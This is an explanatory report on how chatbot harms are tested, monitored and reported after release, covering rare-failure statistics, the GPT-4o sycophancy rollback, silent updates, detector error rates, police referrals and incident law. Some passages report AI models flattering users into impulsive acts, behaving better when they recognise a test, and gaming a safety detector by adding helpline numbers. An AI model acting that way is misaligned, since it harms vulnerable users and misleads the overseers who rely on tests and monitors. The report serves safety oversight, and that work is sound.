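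A rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures in 100 million conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the limit to one in a million, the developer would need three million tests without a failure, and there could still be 100 failures in those 100 million conversations.

The tests also have to be independent. If a developer writes 30 scripts and rewords each one 100 times, it has 3,000 tests. But if the model tends to handle every version of a script the same way, they provide little more information than 30 tests would.

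The people most at risk are rare too. The Decoder reports OpenAI's estimate that, when ChatGPT had 800 million users, about 560,000 of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. At that rate, a random sample of 3,000 users would include only about two such people.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a test. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. They estimate this chance, p, for each prompt and convert it to a score:

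ψ = −log(−log p)

Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above a threshold falls roughly in a straight line as the threshold rises. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate how risky the worst prompt would be in a much larger set.

One study used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of its forecasts about dangerous misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful as an early warning, but a factor of ten is the difference between 100 injured people and 1,000. Each forecast also relies on a line fitted to only ten scores, so it depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those the model will get after release.

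### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, after its tests had failed to detect that the update made the model more sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including one that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

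OpenAI's offline tests, which don't involve live users, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly identify sycophancy as a problem. OpenAI had people researching emotional reliance, but its release process included no test for sycophancy. The company weighed its testers' unease against the favourable results and released the model because users had liked it.

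The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. It changed the hidden instructions late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

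More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because OpenAI's offline tests didn't measure sycophancy and its A/B test measured how much people liked the model, which flattery can increase. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. These changes should help catch another sycophantic model, but not a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

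Models can also often tell tests from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real ChatGPT users. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

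If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. The tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics and deception, so a model might find a simulated conversation about distress harder to recognise as a test. OpenAI cautions in a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

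### Silent updates

Users noticed the GPT-4o update even though OpenAI had not announced it in advance, but other changes can be harder to spot. A silent update alters a deployed system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. A company can make one without retraining the model, by rewriting the hidden instructions, adjusting a filter or routing more messages to a different model.

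In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined how much companies disclose about such changes. They used 29 questions to score nine companies that offer their own models through an API. The questions included whether a company publishes a log of changes and whether customers can keep using an exact version. The mean score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. They also rated seven hosts, which run other companies' models, on a separate four-point scale. Six scored 3 and one scored 2.

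Seven of the nine providers publish numerical results from safety tests, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system they are using is the one the company tested. For example, the system card for GPT-5 reports results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which dated version OpenAI tested. None of the seven providers with a chat page discloses which dated version is running there. A model can also change while its name stays the same. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed in use through ten documented releases in 19 months.

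This seems more a choice than a technical limit. The host Replicate labels each version with a code calculated from its contents, so a researcher can later check whether it has changed.

One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so another scorer might have reached somewhat different totals. The finding that no provider links its system to its tests is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and a single one would have refuted it. A low score means that a company publishes too little for outsiders to check, but it doesn't prove that the company changed anything in secret.

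Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty:

- The capability trigger applies when a change shifts test scores past a threshold, significantly alters what the model refuses to do, or gives it a dangerous new ability. The company then has to repeat its full evaluation.
- The drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move past a threshold, even if the model's name stays the same. The company then has to update its documentation.
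- The component trigger applies when the company changes something around the model, such as its hidden instructions, filters or router. The company then has to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The researchers don't settle where the thresholds should be. They warn that a company could keep its chatbot's answers to the fixed prompts steady while other behaviour changes. They suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

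The triggers would need some adjustment for side effects. The GPT-4o update might not have set off the capability trigger, because a model can become much more flattering without refusing anything new. It would probably have set off the drift trigger, but that would only have required OpenAI to update its documentation. Requiring a full re-evaluation would also make sense when a model becomes more likely, in a fixed set of long conversations, to affirm delusions or encourage dependence.

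### Changes in how people use chatbots

A chatbot can cause new problems even if the company doesn't change it, because people may start using it differently. One of OpenAI's main lessons from April 2025 was that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. This use had not been a primary focus of the company's safety work. A test suite based on earlier use would have included too few of these conversations.

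Montgomery-Taylor's team point out that users also adapt their prompts and expectations as they get to know a model. Some drift from work into personal matters, as Vecchione's interviewees did.

ChatGPT's weekly users have more than doubled since April 2025, so a fault that harms the same share of them would now harm more than twice as many people.

Williams and colleagues measured how often ChatGPT models misbehaved from week to week. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while a single model was in use than between that model and the next. Changes in what people asked may explain part of this, but OpenAI also updated the hidden instructions during those periods, so the study can't separate the two causes. Either way, a measurement from launch week could be misleading a month later.

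### How long test results last

Test results go out of date faster for some products than for others. If a clinic ran a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers and never changed the instructions, its old test results would stay relevant longer than ChatGPT's, though its patients could still start asking about new things.

A company could deal with many product changes by repeating its tests after every update, but it would still miss very rare failures and the kinds of conversation that nobody thought to test. To find those, it needs evidence from real use, and collecting that evidence reduces users' privacy. The case for monitoring therefore also depends on whether it prevents enough harm to justify the loss of privacy.

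### Would better tests be enough?

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI developed a method for testing a new model before release. They take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader counts how many replies are bad. This makes the test much more like real use, and the model is far less likely to recognise it as a test.

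The simulation often predicts correctly whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers looked at 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content, such as hate speech, had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

It did less well on side effects. Before looking at the data from GPT-5.4's release, the researchers predicted that the model would encourage unhealthy reliance in 10.6 of every 100,000 replies. The actual figure was 32.1. Assuming no change from the previous model's rate of 12.6 would have been slightly more accurate. The same was true for replies that reinforced delusions and for unsafe help with self-harm.

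Williams and colleagues think their largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real product, and they have fixed one likely cause. Better engineering could therefore improve the forecasts. But the method reuses old conversations, so it can't predict new kinds of use. It is also poor at forecasting very rare events, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million. And the researchers could discover that their forecast for emotional reliance was wrong only by measuring the real rate after release.

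### Would a staged release or user complaints be enough?

In a staged release, a company might give a new model to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. This limits how many people a bad model can reach, and the company can stop at any point. But it has to measure harm at each stage, which is already a form of monitoring.

The early stages can also be too small to reveal rare problems. At the rates Williams and colleagues measured for emotional reliance, 10,000 replies from each model would include about three bad ones from the new model and one from the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI found that its A/B tests of GPT-5.1 gave "wide error bars" for sensitive conversations for this reason. A company as large as OpenAI could run bigger trials, but a small companion app may not have enough users.

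Detecting slow harms takes time as well as many people. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, people's attachment to warm chatbots grew over a month, and few companies would want to wait that long between stages. A company that did wait would still learn little about changes it made after the last stage.

User complaints helped OpenAI recognise its mistake with GPT-4o within days, but that fault was unusually easy to notice. If a fault affects one user in 100,000, each person who notices it may think it is a one-off.

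Many of the people affected won't complain. Someone who has come to believe a delusion, for example, is likely to think the chatbot was right. Montgomery-Taylor's team conclude that complaints and reports of serious incidents are unlikely to be enough on their own for health AI. Both are still worth collecting, because a user may describe a problem that no test or monitoring system was designed to detect.

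## Monitoring a chatbot after release

Many people harmed by a chatbot never complain, so the company that runs it has to look for them. This takes seven steps: deciding what counts as a sign of harm, choosing which data to check, detecting possible cases, reviewing them, acting on them, using the results in training and tests, and publishing the findings. There is a lot of advice about how to do this but little evidence about what works.

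### What experts know so far

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, set out the difficulties. NIST published their work in March as NIST AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They sorted the material into six categories of monitoring. For a chatbot, these might raise the following questions:

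- Functionality: does it still refer suicidal users to a helpline after an update?
- Operational: how often is it unavailable, and for how long?
- Human factors: do users understand its limits, or do they rely on it too much?
- Security: can a teenager get round its safeguards with a simple trick?
- Compliance: does it follow the laws on children's use?
- Large-scale impacts: does it leave people better off?

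Most side effects fall under human factors or large-scale impacts. Workshop participants devoted a larger share of their discussion to human factors than the papers did, which could mean that researchers have neglected them. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, also identifies a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI, such as the one that may strengthen a delusion.

Several of the barriers matter particularly for chatbots. Privacy promises can stop the company that runs an app from telling the model's developer how people use it. Human reviewers struggle to keep up as a service grows. Competition gives companies a reason to spend money on new features instead of monitoring. There are also no trusted standards, and one participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

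NIST AI 800-4 collects problems and opinions but doesn't test any monitoring methods. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) found that few others have tested them in practice. It reviewed 94 sources, 37 of them academic and the rest from elsewhere, such as companies that sell monitoring tools. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

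The review covers all kinds of machine learning, and the evidence is especially thin for generative AI, where much of it consists of vendors' claims. An untested monitoring tool may still work, but a company that buys one should test it, for example by mixing simulated conversations that contain known problems into its live data and counting how many of those problems the tool finds.

### Define the signal

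A company needs to count both signs of trouble in users' messages, such as talk of suicide, and faults in the chatbot's replies, such as agreement with a delusion. The number of distressed users could rise because more distressed people have signed up, while a count of bad replies would miss harm from replies that look fine individually.

Clinicians should help write the definitions, because the same words can be a symptom or a joke. A user who tells a chatbot "I couldn't live without you" may just be grateful for help with a spreadsheet. OpenAI calls its detailed definitions taxonomies. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes one for emotional reliance, which separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT that harms someone's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

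Even clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is desirable. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT replies in serious mental health situations, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Guessing at random between two options would produce 50% agreement. A company should therefore publish how often its raters agree.

The typical mistake is to choose a signal because it is easy to count. Every company knows how many minutes people spend with its chatbot, but the experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that this is a poor measure of harm.

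### Choose the data

Scanning all conversations gives a company the best chance of finding rare emergencies, but it is also the most intrusive choice. A random sample affects fewer people and can show how common a problem is, provided that the sample is large enough. To estimate a rate p to within a tenth of its value, with 95% confidence, a company needs roughly this many users:

n = (1.96 / 0.1)² × (1 − p) / p

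For a rate of 0.15%, the required sample size is about 256,000. ChatGPT could easily supply a sample that large, but a small companion app could not. Sampling also doesn't help people in danger who aren't in the sample.

Surveys can measure loneliness, sleep and friendships, which people may never mention to a chatbot, but the most unwell or most attached users may not answer. Complaints are also incomplete, but they are easy to collect. A large company could reasonably scan all conversations for emergencies, sample conversations to measure harms that develop more slowly, survey users every few months and read the complaints it receives.

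A common mistake is to rely on chats alone because the company already has them. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, argue for linking three kinds of information:

- Model integration and usage: which apps use a model, and how much.
- Application usage: what people do in each app.
- Impacts and incidents: what happens to people as a result.

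For Nora, the invented 15-year-old who injured herself, these would come mainly from the model's developer, the app's owner and the hospital. The hospital might have treated four other teenagers who used companion apps that month. Only the developer could say whether all those apps ran on the same model.

Stein and colleagues want governments to make these links, much as the US Food and Drug Administration combines data on whole populations with doctors' observations of individual patients. The agency can then add a warning to a drug or withdraw it. Chatbot companies may resist, because figures on who uses which app are valuable to competitors. Some models are also free to download, and people who run one on their own computer may send no usage data to anyone.

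### Analyse conversations without reading them

Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets staff study patterns in conversations without opening individual chats. It works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups summaries that have similar meanings.
3. A language model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people.
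4. Clio arranges the groups under broader themes, which staff can browse.

In 2025 Anthropic used Clio to study emotional conversations and found that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were for support, advice or companionship. Sharma's team used a similar privacy-preserving approach in their 2026 study and found that, among conversations users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't determine why. Claude's users may have changed, for example, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

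Tamkin's team, whom Rao and colleagues quote, describe a "privacy vs. granularity trade-off". Discarding small groups protects people who would be easy to identify, but it could hide a fault that has affected only a few users so far. They also warn that patterns in one company's data may not apply to other chatbots. Because Clio's results are anonymous, a company can't use them to help a particular person in danger. It needs a separate system that can trace a conversation to an account.

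### How many users are in distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress in a given week.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

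ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people.

These are possible signs, not diagnoses, and the same person can appear in more than one row. OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis that might "change materially" as its methods improved. The first two rows are weak evidence of whether ChatGPT harms people, because many people are suicidal or psychotic for other reasons. The figures also leave out anyone who hid their distress from ChatGPT. Because they cover one week, the share of users affected at some point in a year could be much higher.

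OpenAI warned that later figures might not be comparable with these. Williams and colleagues measured how often newer models gave bad replies, so their results don't show whether distress among users has become more common.

### Detect possible cases

Companies typically check messages with fast filters as they arrive, send flagged ones to slower, more thorough classifiers, and periodically search stored logs for problems the filters missed, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). These systems still miss many problems. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. OpenAI found that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because its classifier had underestimated how serious the content was.

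A company can catch more cases by making its detector more sensitive, but it will then flag more people who are in no danger. Suppose a million people use a chatbot in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500, are at risk of suicide. The detector catches 90% of those at risk. The next table shows what happens if it wrongly flags 1% or 0.1% of everyone else.

| | 1% wrongly flagged | 0.1% wrongly flagged |
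|---|---|---|
| At risk and flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| At risk but missed | 150 | 150 |
| Not at risk but flagged | 9,985 | 999 |
| Share of flagged users who are at risk | 12% | 57% |

A detector that is right about 99% of people who aren't at risk sounds accurate. But there are 998,500 such people, so even 1% of them far outnumber the people who need help. In general, if p is the share of users at risk, s the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of other users that it wrongly flags, the share of flagged users who are at risk is:

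sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

False alarms can also distort estimates of how common a problem is. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of unaffected users (f), it would flag 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true rate of 0.15%. The company can correct for this with the formula (flagged share − f) / (s − f), where s is the share of affected users the detector catches, but only if it knows both error rates very precisely. If it thought f was 1.1% instead of 1%, its corrected estimate would be 0.04% instead of 0.15%. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it didn't publish its detectors' error rates alongside its estimates, so outsiders can't tell how far off those estimates might be.

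### Review what the detector finds

With ChatGPT's current number of users, the less precise detector would flag about 13.6 million people a week. If each case took a reviewer five minutes, OpenAI would need about 28,000 full-time reviewers. With the more precise detector, it would need about 5,900. Companies therefore have to choose between hiring many reviewers, using a second automated check, and reviewing only the cases that look most serious.

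Review makes the results much more reliable. Suppose reviewers confirm 80% of the flagged people who are at risk and 2% of the false alarms. They would confirm 1,280 of the 11,335 people whom the less precise detector flagged per million users, and 84% of those confirmed would be at risk. But the detector and the reviewers together would miss 420 of the 1,500 people at risk.

Monitoring typically fails when reviewers get too many alerts and are tempted to dismiss them without reading enough of the conversation. A novelist's murder scene can look like a real plan if the reviewer sees only one message. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company's reviewers consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. This helps them judge an alert correctly, but they also read more of what the user wrote in private.

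### Choose a response

Some responses do little harm if the detector is wrong. A response is worth making if pB > (1 − p)C, where p is now the probability that this person is at risk, B is how much good the response does someone at risk, and C is how much harm it does someone who isn't. This means p has to be greater than C / (B + C).

For example, suppose showing a helpline number does 20 times as much good to a person at risk as it does harm to anyone else. The company should then show it whenever the chance that the user is at risk is above about 5%, so a detector whose flags are right 12% of the time is good enough. If an unexpected police visit does half as much harm to the wrong person as it does good to the right one, that chance would have to be above 33% to justify a visit. These ratios are invented. Police can also injure or frighten a person who really is suicidal, which would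 raise the threshold for a visit further.

Contacting relatives usually does less harm than sending the police, but the harm depends on the relative. A violent husband could learn from an alert that his wife has been planning to leave him, or parents could learn something about their child's sexuality. Companies can reduce this risk by asking users in advance whom to contact. In April 2026 OpenAI said that it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. It already alerts parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if its system and trained reviewers detect possible acute distress. The parents can't see the conversations.

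These alerts may not be reliable. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT with simulated children by the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group. The group found that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases where a child appeared to be in crisis, though the article doesn't say how many cases there were. Still, parents who expect an alert may take silence to mean that their child is safe, so a company that offers alerts should say how often they fail.

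### When to call the police

OpenAI doesn't report users to the police for being a danger to themselves, but it may do so if they threaten others, according to 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Not reporting users at risk of suicide seems right, since a false alarm could bring armed officers to the home of someone who only wanted to talk.

Planned violence is much rarer than suicidal thinking, which makes the false-alarm problem worse. Suppose 1,200 ChatGPT users, or one in a million, are planning an attack. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,080 attackers and about 1.2 million other people. If reviewers again confirmed 80% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones, they would refer 864 attackers and 24,000 innocent people to the police.

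OpenAI must be far more selective than that, because it made just over 200 referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company didn't say how many led to arrests or charges, or how the number compares with earlier quarters. OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but outsiders can't check this claim without that information.

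In one referral, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and described waiting for her in her gym's car park. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, as 박 (2026) reported in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His lawyer said he had no guns, although he had told ChatGPT that he had bought several. Investigators could compare his chats with texts he had sent to the woman, so they didn't have to rely on the chats alone.

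In a less clear case, Brazilian police arrested a farmer, accusing him of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son. The authorities held him for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, OpenAI left out important evidence, because the replies could show whether the chatbot had encouraged him or whether he was using it to write a story. A company that refers someone to the police should hand over both sides of the relevant conversation.

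### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then shot herself. The victims were her mother, her stepbrother, and five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and that human reviewers then considered whether to refer it to the police. They found no "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold at the time. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that OpenAI employees discussed alerting Canadian police before deciding against it. After the police named the killer, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second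 account.

So the detector worked, but the ban that followed was a poor response. If she was dangerous, it protected no one, and she could open another account. If she was only troubled, it took away something she was using without putting her in touch with anyone who could help.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI should have called the police in June 2025, because that depends on what the user wrote and how many others had written similar things without hurting anyone. OpenAI should probably have reported all of them if there were three such accounts, but the police could not have properly investigated 30,000. Her account may have looked less distinctive at the time than it does now that we know how the case ended.

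British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the killer's interactions with its products. These documents could help to answer this. The commissioner is also examining whether ChatGPT's replies could have influenced the killer's behaviour. OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

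OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users, who no longer need to have discussed a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the same account if it found it today. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

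A looser threshold will catch more dangerous people and more harmless ones. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said after meeting OpenAI that internal review alone was not enough. OpenAI could send borderline cases to an independent panel of clinicians and threat-assessment specialists, who could recommend something between a ban and a police visit. The panel could also check a random sample of the cases OpenAI dismissed.

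### Use the results and publish them

When a company finds a fault through monitoring, it can change the hidden instructions within hours, adjust a filter, or retrain the model. Retraining takes longer but deals with the cause. The company should also add the fault to its tests so that later models don't repeat it. OpenAI built its tests for emotional reliance and mental health emergencies around cases that its existing models had handled badly.

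At this step, the model may learn to score well on the detector without getting safer. For example, it might add a helpline number to its reply to every sad message because the detector counts helpline numbers. The company should therefore check its progress with a measure that it didn't use in training. OpenAI's automated test of emotional reliance scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 97%, up from 50% for the previous version, so failures fell by 94%. When clinicians compared the new version with the older GPT-4o on difficult conversations, they found only 42% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians' result is a better guide to how much work remained, but it doesn't prove that the automated test was too generous, because the two results had different baselines.

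The last step is to publish the results, but companies often give numbers that can't be interpreted, such as the 200 police referrals. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it hasn't said which figures the report will contain. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives exact counts of government data requests and of reports about child exploitation, so the company could do the same for violence. A useful report would include the number of people flagged, reviewed and referred, the detector's error rates, and what happened after each kind of referral.

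### Is monitoring worth the loss of privacy?

Some people may tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts because they expect no person to find out. Monitoring takes away some of that privacy, even if no one is ever called as a result. Stored conversations can leak, and governments can demand them. OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026.

People may also say less if they think a company is watching. 虎嗅网 compares this with the *Tarasoff* case, in which California's Supreme Court held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared American states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn potential victims increased homicides by 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients.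 This is one study, and it covers therapy rather than chatbots, but it is a reason to doubt that more reporting always makes people safer.

A company can reduce both problems by analyzing conversations anonymously wherever it doesn't need to know who someone is. The case for monitoring is strongest when the company can fix a fault for everyone without identifying anybody, such as when it discovers that its chatbot endorses delusions in long conversations. The benefits of tracing individual users are less certain, because OpenAI hasn't published what happened after most of its alerts and referrals, so companies should trace users only in cases of serious danger. They should also tell users plainly when they will contact someone, keep information about distress away from advertising, and delete it when they no longer need it.

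Companies also have a reason not to monitor their chatbots for harm. The Raines' lawsuit relies on OpenAI having flagged their son's messages, and families in Tumbler Ridge are suing over an account that OpenAI had found and banned. A company with no detector would have no such record for a court to examine. Lange's "obligation to know" is one reply, and a court might decide that failing to look for a foreseeable harm is careless. But the simplest way to remove the advantage of not knowing is to require every company to monitor.

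### What the law requires

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release. Providers must write a monitoring plan, actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring should be proportionate to the risks.

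The Act counts a system as high-risk if it is intended for certain listed purposes, such as recruitment or marking exams, or if it is part of certain regulated products, including many medical devices. A therapy chatbot sold as a medical device could therefore be covered. A general-purpose assistant or companion chatbot usually isn't, even if many people use it for therapy, because the classification depends mainly on what the provider intends. Emotion recognition is a listed purpose only when it uses biometric data, so a companion chatbot might have to be monitored if it judges a user's mood from her voice, but not if it relies on what she types.

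The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) covers some of the models behind these chatbots. It is voluntary, but following it helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers who sign this chapter agree to monitor these models after release, for example by collecting users' feedback and giving independent evaluators access. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

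The chapter names four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation comes closest to the side effects of chatbots, but the code mainly covers strategic attempts to influence large populations or important decision-makers. Developers must also consider other systemic risks, including those to public health, but they can decide for themselves whether emotional dependence is one. The code places no duties on a small company that runs a companion app on another developer's model, so it would not have required the owner of Nora's app to read her messages.

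California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, comes closer to covering such an app. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, but not how many users needed a referral and never got one.

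## Reporting incidents and measuring whether harm is growing

An incident report describes a particular event in enough detail for someone outside the company to investigate it. A yearly count of crisis referrals, like the one California will require, doesn't show what happened to anyone. Several incident reports together may reveal a fault that no single hospital or app owner could see. But governments and researchers define incidents differently, few chatbot companies have to report them, and a rising number of reports doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots are becoming more dangerous.

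### What counts as an incident

As a test case, suppose a man believes his neighbours are signalling with their porch lights. A chatbot agrees with him every evening for six weeks, until he ends up in a psychiatric hospital.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, has the broadest of four widely used definitions of an incident. It covers "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" that involves an AI system. The man's case qualifies once someone alleges that the chatbot played a part. If his sister had got him to a doctor in time, it could still have qualified as a near harm.

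The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, counts something as an AI incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to actual harm, such as an injury to someone's health. An incident can be a series of events, so the definition can cover a delusion that grew over six weeks. Before the man fell ill, the OECD would have called his conversations a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to an incident. Someone still has to judge whether the chatbot contributed to his illness, which is often hard to establish.

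The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" similarly, but an injury counts only if it causes death or serious harm to a person's health. A stay in a psychiatric hospital plausibly qualifies. However, the Act's main reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose assistant usually isn't one. The man's case could therefore be a serious incident that nobody has to report under that duty.

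California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, clearly excludes him. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of "critical safety incident" it covers:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
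- a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A chatbot that flatters a man into psychosis does none of these things. The law limits "catastrophic risk" to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a fault that hospitalized thousands of people in separate incidents would probably not qualify.

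Some definitions of an incident exclude slow harms. The AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, limits incidents to "a sudden known or unknown event that becomes public", which leaves out the man's delusion because it was neither sudden nor public.

Sidhu and colleagues also ask how to count a failure that recurs. If one update to a chatbot sends 40 people to hospital, a database could record one incident or 40. Recording one would understate the harm, but recording 40 would make the common cause hard to see, so it seems best to record a single fault and list the 40 people under it.

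Near misses are another gap in reporting. If the woman who got no helpline number at three in the morning came to no harm, the AI Incident Database could still record her case, but the OECD and EU definitions of an incident would exclude it. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses to find dangers before anyone is injured. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely used system does this for AI.

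### Who has to report, and by when

Three sets of rules are the most relevant. The deadlines under the first run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office in some cases | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028 |
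| EU AI Act, Article 55, with deadlines from the voluntary Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | California Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |

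New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, uses California's definition of an incident, so it will leave out the same cases.

The start date for Article 73 has moved. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems with listed purposes, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The European Commission's web page about its draft reporting guidance, *AI Act* (2025), still gives the earlier date of August 2026.

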